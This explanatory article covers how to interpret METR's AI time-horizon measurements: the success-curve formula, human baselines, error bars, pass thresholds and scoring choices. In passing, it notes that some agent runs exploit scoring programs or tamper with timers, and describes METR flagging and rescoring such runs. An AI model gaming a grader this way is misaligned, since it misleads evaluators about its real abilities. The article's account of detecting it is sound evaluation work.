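# Interpreting AI Success Rates on Tasks of Different Human Completion Times

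## What a success rate at a given task length means

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for deciding whether an attempt succeeded. The result is usually the percentage of tasks a model completed, which means little without knowing the tasks, because a score of 60% can reflect great ability on one benchmark and very little on another. Some benchmarks therefore also record how long a skilled person needs for each task. Researchers can then report how often a model succeeds on tasks that take people ten minutes, two hours or a full day.

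The best-known measurements of this kind come from METR, a research non-profit that tests what AI models can do on their own. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced METR's summary figure, the time horizon, which is the task length, in human completion time, at which a model succeeds with a chosen probability, usually 50%. In the AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, a co-author, explained that ordinary benchmarks cover a narrow band of difficulty, so models go from failing almost everything to passing almost everything, and the scores then no longer distinguish between models. Using human time allowed METR to compare models released many years apart on a single scale.

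METR's chart of time horizons against release dates is now read far outside the field. According to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), enthusiasts cite it as proof that AI will soon match skilled people at most work, and worried observers cite it as a sign of catastrophe, although it measures neither job losses nor the odds of an AI takeover. People often misread the chart because its measures are complex, according to an MIT Technology Review judgment relayed in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The Newsroom America article also reports that METR's newest measurements, published by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added tasks that take people far longer than the original ones.

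### The terms, on one small programming job

One task in METR's collection is to write a Python script that converts data from JSON, a common text format for structured information, into a different layout. The worker has to infer the conversion rules from example files. Kwa and colleagues list the human completion time for this task as 56 minutes.

A task's human completion time is how long a skilled person takes to finish it. These times mostly come from baselines, which are timed attempts by paid, skilled people. Suppose three of them finish a task in 40, 50 and 90 minutes. METR would multiply the three times and take the cube root, which gives a geometric mean of about 56 minutes. The ordinary average is 60. Rein told AXRP that some people take much longer than others, and the geometric mean keeps them from dominating the estimate.

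A run is one independent attempt by a model at one task, with no memory of earlier attempts. If the task is to write a script, a grading program might give the finished script new data and compare the output with the right answer. If the benchmark records only pass or fail, the run has a binary outcome. The grader could instead record the share of the data that came out right, say 0.9. This is a graded score, and it still gives most of the credit to a script that mishandles one awkward case. METR fits its time horizons to binary outcomes, so it first converts graded scores to passes and failures using a pass threshold, the lowest score that counts as a pass. With a threshold of 0.95, the script that scored 0.9 fails.

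The success rate is the share of attempts that count as passes, over a stated set of tasks and runs. If an AI passes six of eight runs at the conversion job, its success rate on that job is 75%. If we add forty other tasks of about an hour, with eight runs each, the success rate on one-hour tasks is the share of all 328 runs that pass. That figure might also be 75%, but it would describe the whole group of tasks, and the conversion job could be among the easiest or the hardest of them.

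### The success curve

No benchmark has many tasks of exactly one length. METR (2026), in a March note on its modelling assumptions, counts only about 230 tasks between one second and a little over 20 hours of human time, with none above 30 hours. For this reason METR does not compute a separate success rate for every length. It fits one smooth curve to all of a model's results, and the "success rate at 8 hours" is usually a value on that curve, which tasks of 3 or 15 hours have helped to fix. The formula for the success curve is

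p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is human completion time and p(t) the probability that the model passes a task of that length. When t equals h, the ratio t/h is 1 and the probability is one half, whatever the value of b. So h is the 50% time horizon. The other parameter, b, sets the steepness, meaning how fast success falls as tasks get longer. METR writes the same curve as σ(b(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and a line of algebra turns one form into the other. To fit the curve, METR looks for the h and b under which the recorded passes and failures would have been most probable.

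Take an invented model with h = 8 hours and b = 0.8.

| Human completion time | Probability of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 94% |
| 1 hour | 84% |
| 2 hours | 75% |
| 4 hours | 64% |
| 8 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 36% |
| 32 hours | 25% |

The success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer, with no sudden drop at 8 hours. The model passes three quarters of the 2-hour tasks, half of the 8-hour tasks and a quarter of the 32-hour tasks. The pattern is easier to see in odds, the ratio of passes to failures. Rearranging the formula gives p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^b, so every doubling of task length divides the odds of success by 2^b, which is about 1.74 here. The odds are 1 to 1 at 8 hours and 1 to 1.74 at 16 hours, which is the 36% success rate in the table.

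Solving the formula for task length gives h(1/p − 1)^(1/b) as the time horizon for any success rate p. The invented model's 80% time horizon is 8 × (1/4)^1.25, or about 1.4 hours. Its 99% time horizon is about a minute and a half, though a real benchmark can't be expected to measure the horizon precisely at such a high success rate. The value b = 0.8 is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, and here the 80% horizon is 5.7 times shorter.

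Two models with the same 50% horizon can differ substantially in how reliable they are on shorter tasks, depending on the steepness of the curve. With b = 2 and the same 8-hour horizon, success would be 94% at 2 hours and 20% at 16 hours, and the 80% horizon would be 4 hours. In a January note on the limits of the time horizon, METR (2026) warns against concluding that people can delegate every task shorter than the 50% horizon, since some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more.

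The formula assumes that each doubling of human time reduces the model's odds of success by the same factor, whether from 3 minutes to 6 or from 3 hours to 6. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty for the AI systems barely rose between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, and elsewhere it rose roughly as the formula assumes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. This is mildly reassuring about the formula's use on long tasks, since the flat stretch lies among the short ones. But the formula uses a single pair of parameters for all task lengths, so a poor fit on short tasks can shift its values for long ones.

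### Working time, and a thousand small problems

The hours in an 8-hour horizon measure how long the work would take a person, and the model's own working time does not enter the calculation. Many people misread the figure as how long the model can work, and METR addresses this first in the questions and answers on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. AI agents, which are models that can use tools and act step by step, are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. They look fewer things up and need fewer actions, often writing in one go code that a person would build up by trial and error. If the invented model were five times as fast as a person, it would finish an 8-hour task in just over an hour and a half.

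Running unattended for 30 hours does not show that a model has a 30-hour horizon, because a competent person might have finished the same task in an afternoon.

Short tasks that can be done independently do not add up to a long task. If a model solves a thousand math problems that each take a person one hour, METR counts this as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could take one problem each and all finish within the hour. Searching ten million words of text for a few particular facts is not a long task either, because the text can be divided among many people. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

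The two readings give very different success rates on the invented curve. The rate at one hour is 84%, so the model would solve roughly 840 of the thousand problems. The rate at a thousand hours is 2%, which doesn't apply to the batch of math problems. It would also be a weak guide to a true thousand-hour project, because a thousand hours is far beyond the longest timed tasks.

Plenty of real work falls between the batch and the single long chain, and the definition becomes less clear for tasks that take months. In METR's January note, Thomas Kwa, the original paper's lead author, writes that METR's tasks are self-contained, while most jobs that take people months involve other people. He says there is no right answer to whether an AI with a three-year horizon would match a person who gets regular feedback from a manager or one who gets none, because none of the tasks include any interaction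 with a human.

### Whose hours, what success, which probability

To interpret a figure such as "50% at 8 hours", a reader needs to know who would take 8 hours, what counts as success, and what the probability is taken over.

METR's task lengths refer to the time a skilled professional needs when new to the project, which METR compares to the position of a new hire or a freelance contractor. In a small test on METR's own software, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers to fix the same issues, so a contractor's 8-hour task might take a maintainer roughly half an hour to an hour and a half. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error as large as the spread between the individuals timed would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Cotra (2026), in *I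 underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that human times for the longest tasks are more often guessed than measured.

A deeper worry is that hours may not fully capture how difficult a task is. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, raised this with Rein by comparing multiplying 67 by 34 by hand with solving a simple differential equation. People who can do both need about the same time for each, yet the equation seems harder. Rein replied that the measure excludes the rarity of expertise by design, in the hope of capturing something closer to the number of actions a task requires, and added that this was still an open area. An 8-hour task in this sense is long for a suitable person, but not necessarily one that few people could do.

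What counts as success depends on the grader. An automatic check can pass a conversion script that no colleague would want to maintain, because its output is right on every test file. It can also fail a script that falls just short of the threshold but would save its user most of an hour. The success rate can therefore overstate or understate how much useful work an AI does. METR's follow-up suggests that overstatement deserves more attention, since METR reports that agents' performance drops substantially when it scores their work as a whole instead of by an automatic check.

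A 50% success rate on 8-hour tasks can result from different patterns of success. Suppose a model makes eight runs at each of ten such tasks and passes 40 of the 80 runs. It may have passed four of the eight runs on every task, in which case a user whose first attempt failed would do well to try again. Or it may have passed all eight runs on five of the tasks and none on the other five, in which case trying again would waste time. METR places its own results somewhere between these two cases.

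## Benchmark experiments: timing people and running models

METR's success curves combine timed attempts by people with runs by AI models on the same tasks. A success rate "at 8 hours" can therefore be wrong because METR misjudged either the model's work or how long the tasks take people.

### Choosing the tasks

METR's first collection, TH1, dates from March 2025 and has 170 tasks. Kwa and colleagues took 97 of them from HCAST, a METR benchmark of software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning tasks that take people between one minute and 30 hours. Seven more are machine-learning research problems from another METR benchmark, RE-Bench, and METR assigns each a length of eight hours. In one, the worker writes fast code for a graphics chip, and in another, the worker repairs a language model whose internal word table is in the wrong order. The remaining 66 are single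 steps that take one to 30 seconds, such as picking which of four files probably contains a password. METR wrote them because GPT-3 passed none of the longer tasks, so without very short ones the collection could not have placed the oldest models on the scale.

A program scores every task, so each one must have an answer that code can check and instructions that an outsider can understand. A single mistake has serious consequences in very few of the tasks.

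To see how much this tidiness matters, Kwa and colleagues checked the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks for 16 features of messy work, such as mistakes that the worker can't undo and surroundings that change on their own. The average task had 3.2 of these features and none had more than 8, whereas writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15. Each extra feature was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower than expected from the task's length alone. The researchers chose the features partly because they expected current models to struggle with them, so the effect may be exaggerated. Even so, a success rate measured on METR's eight-hour tasks probably overstates success on a typical eight-hour job.

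The second collection, TH1.1, followed in January 2026. *Time Horizon 1.1* reports that METR added 73 HCAST tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, for a total of 228. Most of the removals and revisions dealt with confusing instructions, faulty scoring, or tasks that a model could pass by cheating. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only 5 of those 31, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates.

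### Timing the people

For the longer tasks, METR hires people who work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They work in the same computing environment as the AI agents, and METR records their screens and audio to prevent cheating. They earn bonuses for completing a task and for completing it faster than others. For tasks that take a few seconds, METR timed its own employees on a custom web page, because the usual setup adds seconds or tens of seconds to every measurement.

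For TH1, METR used more than 800 baselines, totaling 2,529 hours of work. On the very short tasks, 236 of 249 attempts succeeded, but on the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks only about half did (286 of 558). Kwa and colleagues had no usable baseline for 21 HCAST tasks, so they estimated the lengths from informal test runs and the times for similar tasks.

The geometric mean includes only the times from successful attempts. Kwa and colleagues found that it predicts the models' results better than the ordinary average does. In METR's January note, Kwa says the ordinary average is about 25% higher, so switching to it could turn an 8-hour task into a 10-hour one.

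For RE-Bench, METR gave people eight hours to score as high as they could, then set the pass threshold at the average score of those who had worked for seven to nine hours. A skilled person who spends eight hours on one of these tasks should therefore pass only about half the time.

Kwa and colleagues also watched recordings of 50 baselines. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent a quarter to three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This overhead inflates the lengths of short tasks but hardly affects long ones. Across the recordings, people spent more than a quarter of their time looking up things they had once known, such as how to forward a network port.

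### Running the models and fitting the curve

A model acts on a computer through a scaffold, which is software that passes its commands to the machine and returns the results. Before the measurement, METR tries the model on a small separate set of tasks to choose a scaffold and remove spurious failures. Kwa and colleagues made about eight runs per task. More recent measurements use six, according to METR's results page, or roughly a thousand runs per model. Each of these runs has a limit on time and on the amount of text the model can process. Language models and keyword searches flag runs that may have passed by exploiting the scoring program, and several human reviewers then decide whether to rescore them. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

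A success rate depends on the scaffold as well as the model. When METR moved from its own evaluation software, Vivaria, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute develops, it tested five models on the TH1 tasks under both. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 50% time horizon was 122 minutes under Vivaria and 164 under Inspect, while o3's was 94 minutes under Vivaria and 78 under Inspect. These differences are small relative to the error bars, but METR found that o3 and GPT-4o scored significantly higher under Vivaria.

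METR next converts any graded scores to passes and failures, and weights the tasks so that families of similar tasks do not dominate. Each task in a family of n gets a weight of 1/√n, so nine crossword tasks count as much as three unrelated tasks. METR then fits the success curve to the weighted results.

The first collection could establish little about long tasks. In the raw results, o3 had an average success rate of 65% on HCAST, a broad mix of tasks, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of 58%. On the seven eight-hour RE-Bench tasks, the rates were 40% and 4%. This tenfold difference could be due to the tasks' length or their subject, since all seven are machine-learning research problems.

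### What the error bars cover

Kwa and colleagues at METR compute their error bars with a bootstrap, a method that estimates how much the horizon would change if the tasks and runs had been slightly different. They draw task families at random, putting each back after it is drawn, so some appear more than once and others not at all. They then draw tasks within those families, and runs within those tasks, in the same way. They fit the success curve to the resampled data and record the horizon. They repeat this 10,000 times, and the error bar is the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

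The January 2026 estimates show the ranges this produces. Horizons are in minutes, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Model | 50% time horizon, TH1 | 50% time horizon, TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 (4.0 to 16.1) | 3.6 (1.6 to 7.5) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28 to 94) | 60 (32 to 106) |
| o3 | 94 (48 to 165) | 121 (74 to 201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68 to 281) | 214 (117 to 480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 320 (170 to 729) |

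For Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest model in the table, TH1 gave a horizon of just under five hours, with an upper limit of 21 hours. The upper limit is so high because the model failed few tasks. If a random draw leaves out several of the hardest ones, there is little evidence of where the model stops succeeding, and the fitted curve crosses 50% at a much longer task length. TH1.1, which has twice as many long tasks, lowered the upper limit to about 12 hours. Kwa writes in the January note that he has no idea whether the model's "true" horizon is 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

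Errors in different models' estimated horizons tend to be correlated, because an unusually easy selection of tasks raises every model's horizon. Comparisons between models are therefore somewhat more reliable than their separate intervals suggest. Kwa still sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

Revising the task collection changed some estimates considerably. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and that of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although most of the tasks were the same. Both changes steepened the trend, and the doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days under TH1 to 131 under TH1.1. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, a natural result of adding tasks without a strict selection rule.

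The error bars also leave out mistakes in the analysis. In March 2026 METR corrected its use of regularisation, which discourages extreme parameter values in the fit, and reported that the correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The newest entries in the table may therefore be somewhat too high. The bootstrap also treats every human completion time as exact, including those METR guessed. When ErnestScribbler added the uncertainty in the human times, the intervals widened by only 14%, because the choice of tasks already contributes so much uncertainty. A consistent error in the human times is more serious, since it would move every horizon in the same direction.

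### Why the hours resemble a new hire's

Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to resolve real issues from one of METR's code projects, which fits METR's comparison with new hires. In one issue, a plotting step crashed because a file path did not exist. A maintainer fixed it in 5 minutes and a contractor in 81. Another issue required simple comments in ten Python files, which took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 93.

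Three AI models attempted these issues, and none of them completed the comments task in 30 runs. Models of the time could do most five-minute tasks, so this failure is strange if the task's length is 5 minutes. It is unsurprising if the length is 93 minutes, because the strongest of the three, o1, had a 50% horizon of 39 minutes. Across the issues, contractors' times predicted the models' results reasonably well, but maintainers' times did not. However, contractors often struggled because they didn't know the tools the project used, while the models knew the tools but had trouble with the wider context of the code.

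The finding that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers rests on four issues, all of which maintainers fixed in 20 minutes or less. The lowest multiple comes from a contractor whose fix wasn't good enough to use, so the real gap on that issue was probably larger. The differences in minutes are more regular than the multiples. Contractors took 64, 76, 88 and 93 minutes longer than maintainers, as one would expect if an outsider needs roughly an hour and a quarter to get oriented, whatever the task. If so, the gap would matter much less for long tasks, and a contractor's 8-hour task might take a maintainer well over six hours, while the multiple implies an hour and a half or less. Four short issues aren't enough to show whether the gap is closer to a fixed number of minutes or a fixed multiple, and the one long issue in the test, which took a maintainer almost four hours, has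 no contractor time to compare.

METR designs its benchmark tasks to need little background knowledge, so the gap should be smaller on them than on METR's own code. The contractors are probably more skilled than the average software engineer, which shortens the measured times, but Kwa notes that top engineers, such as those at AI laboratories, would be faster still.

### Failed attempts and the human horizon

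METR discards the roughly half of longer baselines that failed. The practical reason, according to Kwa and colleagues, is that estimating how people's chance of success on each task rises with the time they spend would take far more baselines than METR could collect. The principled reason is that many failures had little to do with the task itself. Some people lacked the right expertise, and others stopped for no clear reason, perhaps because they were bored or interrupted. The pay scheme made this worse. METR rewarded successful baselines, so a contractor who ran into difficulty could earn more by guessing quickly or giving up and moving on to another task.

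Discarding people's failed attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are. Suppose five people attempt a task, two finish in 5 and 6 hours, and three are still stuck when they stop after 8. The geometric mean of the successful times is about 5.5 hours, but if the other three would have needed more than 8 hours, the median time for the group is also more than 8. A model that passes this task is then credited with a 5.5-hour task when the true length may be over 8 hours. The distortion is greatest for the longest tasks, where often fewer than half of the people succeeded, and Kwa and colleagues expect their estimates for those tasks to be too low.

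Kwa and colleagues fitted a success curve to the human attempts, just as they do for a model, and found a 50% time horizon of about 1.5 hours, even though they had paid people to spend up to 8 hours on a task. The same distortion explains this low figure, because the task lengths come only from the people who succeeded, while the success rate counts everyone. In the example above, people pass a task with a measured length of 5.5 hours only 40% of the time.

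Kwa and colleagues consider the 1.5-hour figure artificially low because so many of the failures seem to result from the pay scheme. They also warn against comparing it directly with a model's horizon. That comparison would imply that o3, whose horizon is about 110 minutes in the same paper, had already beaten METR's contractors in early 2025. Still, a model's 50% success rate on long tasks should not be measured against a human rate of 100%, since METR's paid professionals failed more often than they succeeded on tasks of several hours. Nobody knows how often they would have succeeded with a good reason to persist, so nobody can say whether a model's 50% falls short of what skilled people can do, or by how much.

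Failed attempts also give evidence about how long a task takes. Kwa's January note mentions survival analysis, a set of methods from medical statistics for cases where observation stops before the event of interest happens. These methods treat a person giving up after three hours as evidence that the task takes more than three hours. In the November 2026 reanalysis, ErnestScribbler found that taking failed attempts into account raised the models' horizons by 28 to 47%, which would turn a horizon of 8 hours into one of 10 to 12. The correction depends on why people stopped. Of two people who quit after an hour, one who saw no way forward might have needed days, while one who left for a better-paid task might have been nearly done.

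The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis. If every task takes 40% longer than METR thinks, every model's horizon is 40% longer, but the doubling time stays the same. Kwa and colleagues make a similar point about forecasts. Starting from o1's 39 minutes and a doubling time of 218 days, they calculate that models would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, after 4.8 years. Halving all the horizons would delay that by about 0.6 years, and doubling the doubling time would delay it by 4.8 years.

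This reassurance holds only if the error is about the same for short and long tasks. Kwa and colleagues found a counterexample in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems with completion times estimated by human annotators. They had contractors attempt four problems that annotators had put at under 15 minutes, and the contractors took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. On two problems estimated at one to four hours, the contractors took between two and three hours, so those estimates were about right. The annotators had imagined an engineer who already knew the code a little, which probably explains part of the underestimates. Because the estimates were too low mainly for easy problems, the weaker models' horizons came out too short, and progress looked faster than it was. The doubling time on SWE-bench Verified was about 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models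 of the same period.

METR's tasks cover a much wider range of lengths, from seconds to many hours, so Kwa argues that an error that grows with length would have little effect on the long-run doubling time. Recent trends are more sensitive to such errors. His colleague Tom Cunningham has pointed out that most of the longer tasks have no baselines, so a consistent misjudgement of their length could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. ErnestScribbler also suggests that METR may have given its harder tasks to its stronger contractors, though this can't be checked with the available data. If it did, long tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical professional, and METR would underestimate the newest models' horizons more than the older models'.

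### Beyond 16 hours

By the spring of 2026, TH1.1 had too few long tasks to measure the best models reliably. On 8 May, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results page, it also posted a notice: "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite." A model's horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. To estimate it, METR needs a good number of tasks around that length, including some that the model fails. If a model fails only four or five of the longest tasks, a single task with a faulty scoring program can shift its horizon by hours. A figure above 16 hours therefore shows that the model passes most of the tasks in TH1.1, but it is only a rough estimate of the model's horizon.

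Kinniment and colleagues published the results from TH2, the collection with much longer tasks, on 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America, the update also covers more open-ended work, including tasks that call for judgement. For tasks this long, it is hard to avoid estimating human times. The 2,529 hours of baselines behind TH1 would cover one attempt each at only 63 tasks of 40 hours. If half of the attempts failed, as they did on the longer tasks in TH1, METR would have successful times for about 30 tasks, each from one person. In the SWE-bench comparison, the annotators' estimates were close for the longer problems, which is mildly encouraging, but there were only two such problems, each taking a few hours.

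*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by the news site The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. METR's error bars have usually been about a factor of two in each direction, and wider for models near the limit of the task collection. If the error bars for these models are no narrower than usual, a 40-hour horizon is compatible with anything from 20 to 80 hours.

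Faisal also gives a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months (about 110 days), or a tenfold increase every year. This is much shorter than the seven months that Kwa and colleagues found for 2019 to 2025, but it falls between the two recent rates under TH1.1, which were 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. Because the tasks and periods differ, these figures are weak evidence that progress has sped up or slowed within the last three years.

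Such rapid growth makes errors in the human hours less important for some purposes. Failed attempts add 28 to 47% to the horizons, which models gain in one to two months if horizons double every 3.6 months. Even a large systematic error, which ErnestScribbler calculated as a factor of 2.3, corresponds to little more than four months of progress. A forecaster who wants to know when models will reach a given horizon can tolerate an error of that size. It matters far more to a manager with a 40-hour project to assign today, because a horizon estimated at 40 hours could really be 17 hours or 92.

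## Scoring rules: how partial credit becomes a pass or a failure

A model's success rate also depends on where METR draws the line between a pass and a failure. The line is obvious for some tasks, including all of METR's tasks that take people a few seconds. For example, a model asked which of four files probably contains a password either picks the right one or doesn't. A model can get a longer task partly right, for example by speeding up a program but not by as much as the instructions asked. HCAST's scoring programs return a number between 0 and 1 for every run. Kwa and colleagues report that for many tasks the number is always 0 or 1. For the others, it can be anything in between.

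### Where the thresholds come from

For each task with a graded score, METR chooses a pass threshold to represent human performance. In HCAST, the threshold is the target score that METR gave the people it timed. In one eight-hour task in TH1, the worker has to speed up a tool that tests trading strategies on past data, aiming for a 30-fold improvement. If 30-fold is the threshold, a run that reaches 25-fold counts as a failure, the same as a run whose program crashes.

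METR uses the same target to judge which human attempts are successful, so a task's length and a model's success rate refer to the same standard of work. METR therefore couldn't lower the target for models alone. Lowering it would make the task shorter as well as easier, because people would reach the target sooner.

HCAST measures how long it takes to reach a fixed score, whereas RE-Bench sets research problems with an eight-hour limit and measures the score reached. The quantities Kwa and colleagues list show that most RE-Bench tasks have no natural finishing point.

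| RE-Bench task | What the scoring program measures |
|---|---|
| Speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model | Logarithm of the time the script takes on 1,000 examples |
| Write fast graphics-chip code for a running total | Logarithm of the time taken on 100 billion random inputs |
| Repair a language model whose word table is scrambled | log(loss − 1.5) on a collection of web text |
| Build a text model without division or exponentiation | log(loss − 1.5) on the same collection |
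| Predict the best size and training length for a model from much smaller experiments | Loss under the proposed settings, plus the error in the predicted loss |
| Turn a small version of GPT-2 into a chatbot | Share of comparisons won against two other versions, with another model as judge |
| Get GPT-3.5 to solve programming-contest problems in the language Rust | Share of 175 unseen problems solved |

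The logarithms reward proportional gains. Cutting the fine-tuning script's runtime from 20 minutes to 10 improves the score as much as cutting it from 10 to 5. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Subtracting 1.5 from the loss before taking the logarithm gives extra weight to progress near that level, so going from 3.5 to 2.5 improves the score as much as going from 2.5 to 2.0.

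RE-Bench converts results measured in seconds, losses and win rates to a common scale so that they can be averaged. The solution supplied at the start scores 0, a reference solution scores 1, and work that beats the reference scores above 1.

METR's threshold for each RE-Bench task is the average human score after about eight hours, and a high score can pull that average above what most people reach. For example, if five people score 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4 and 1.2, the average is 0.5 and only one of them reaches it. The people who worked on RE-Bench also had access to AI tools, so Kwa and colleagues warn that their scores may overstate what people achieve unaided. If so, the thresholds are too strict, and a model's success rate on these tasks understates how often it matches an unaided professional's day of work.

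TH1.1 uses the same method as TH1, according to METR's results page. Such thresholds are harder to set for work that requires judgement, because people may disagree about both the score and the target. Newsroom America says TH2 includes work of this kind.

### How much the threshold matters

Suppose a model attempts an eight-hour task five times and scores 0.2, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0. The average score is 0.7. If the pass threshold is 0.85, two of the five attempts pass, so the success rate is 40%. If the threshold is 0.75, the attempt that scored 0.8 also passes, and the success rate is 60%.

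The effect is larger on the time horizon than on the success rate. If all of a model's runs looked like these five, and its success curve had a steepness of 0.8, as in the first section's example, the horizons would be as follows.

| Scoring rule | Result at 8 hours | Implied 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Pass at 0.85 or more | 40% | 4.8 hours |
| Pass at 0.75 or more | 60% | 13.3 hours |
| Average of the graded scores | 0.70 | 23 hours |

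These figures overstate the effect on a real benchmark, where many tasks are scored only 0 or 1, so the threshold doesn't affect their results. They also assume the task takes people eight hours whatever the threshold. If people reach 0.75 after five hours, it becomes a five-hour task under the lower threshold, and a 60% success rate at five hours implies a horizon of 8.3 hours instead of 13.3. Timing people against the same target therefore removes much, but not all, of the arbitrariness in METR's thresholds.

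The gap between partial credit and complete success widens when a job has many parts. Take a job with 20 independent parts, and a model that gets each part right 95% of the time. On average it earns 95% credit. The chance that all 20 parts are right is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or 36%. Thresholds between these extremes give very different answers:

| Parts that must be right | Success rate |
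|---|---|
| At least 18 of 20 | 92% |
| At least 19 of 20 | 74% |
| All 20 | 36% |

To finish the whole job correctly 90% of the time, the model would have to get each part right about 99.5% of the time. That improvement would multiply its rate of complete success by two and a half but raise its average credit by less than five points, so anyone tracking only average credit would think very little had changed.

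Whether 95% or 36% better describes the result depends on the job. If the parts are 20 product descriptions for a shop, the owner can use the 19 good ones and rewrite the other. By METR's definition this wouldn't be a long task, since 20 people could each write one description. If the parts are 20 changes to a payroll system that has to run tonight, one faulty change may make the other 19 useless. Long tasks in METR's sense are more like the payroll changes because their parts depend on each other, which favours a strict threshold.

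### Binary outcomes or graded scores

A good reason to prefer binary outcomes is that they are easier to compare across tasks. A score of 0.7 can mean that a chatbot won 70% of its comparisons or that a program closed 70% of the gap to a reference solution, and there is no reason to think these are equally good. The standard "as good as a skilled person's work" applies to both. It also fits what people normally mean by "done". A client who ordered a working data converter will probably not pay 70% of the price for one that mishandles three files in ten.

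Binary outcomes are also less sensitive to outliers. Suppose five runs each make a script twice as fast, and a sixth tampers with the timer to show a thousandfold speed-up. Averaged on a logarithmic scale, the six runs show a speed-up of almost sixfold, which is not close to any run's result. With a pass threshold of threefold, the only error is one undeserved pass in six runs.

But a threshold discards information. If the threshold is 0.85, a run that scores 0.84 and one that scores 0 both count as failures. This matters most on the hardest tasks, where weaker models hardly ever pass. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 4% success rate on RE-Bench corresponds to roughly two passes in 56 runs, which gives very little information about how close the other 54 came to passing. If a later model passed three times, the pass count would not be enough to tell whether it was better or luckier, but the graded scores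 might show a clear improvement.

Graded scores also need fewer runs. In the example with five runs, the standard error is 0.14 for the average score and 0.24 for the success rate at a threshold of 0.85. METR would need about three times as many runs to estimate the success rate as precisely as the average score. This advantage is smaller for the time horizon, because much of the uncertainty comes from which tasks are in the collection, and more runs of the same tasks don't reduce it.

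But partial credit can also reward work that nobody can use. A program might earn 0.6 for passing 60% of its tests and still lose the user's data. A graded score usually reflects how much of the work matches the answer key, but the user cares how much work is left. These can differ widely, because finding the one wrong line in a nearly correct program may take longer than rewriting the program. People who judge finished work as a whole can be stricter than a scoring program. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the research group Epoch AI's standard for its own employees.

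METR's test on its own software used a scale that avoids part of this problem. According to Kwa and colleagues, maintainers gave 0 to a fix that needed fundamental rework, 0.25 to one that needed minor changes before they could accept it, 0.75 to one with small blemishes that they could accept anyway, and 1 to one that was ready as it stood. No score falls between 0.25 and 0.75, so the obvious place for a threshold is in that gap, which also separates usable work from unusable work. But the success rate still can't be worked out from an average on this scale. On one issue, o1 averaged 0.875 over six runs. That could mean three perfect fixes and three with acceptable blemishes, or five perfect fixes and one that the maintainers couldn't accept.

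### Fitting the curve to fractions

It is possible to keep the success curve and drop the threshold. When METR fits the curve to binary outcomes, each run contributes

y · ln p(t) + (1 − y) · ln(1 − p(t))

to a total, where y is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and p(t) is the curve's value at the task's length. The best curve is the one with the highest total. Nothing in the formula requires y to be a whole number, so a run that scored 0.7 can enter with y = 0.7, as if it were seven tenths of a pass and three tenths of a failure.

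The calculation works, but the horizon becomes the task length at which the model's expected score is one half. A model that completes half of its eight-hour tasks and makes no progress on the rest has an expected score of 0.5, and so does a model that gets halfway through every one and never finishes. Many employers would find the first model useful, but there might be none who could use the second. If the 20-part job takes a person eight hours and the curve's steepness is again 0.8, complete success 36% of the time implies a horizon of about 4 hours, while 95% credit implies one of more than 300 hours.

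The choice between binary and continuous scoring seems to matter less for the trend over time. Kwa and colleagues used continuous scoring as a check on their results, and o3 was still above the long-run trend, as it was with binary scoring. This is reassuring about the speed of progress, but it doesn't tell us how often a model will finish an eight-hour job, because partial credit could raise every model's horizon severalfold without changing how fast the horizons grow.

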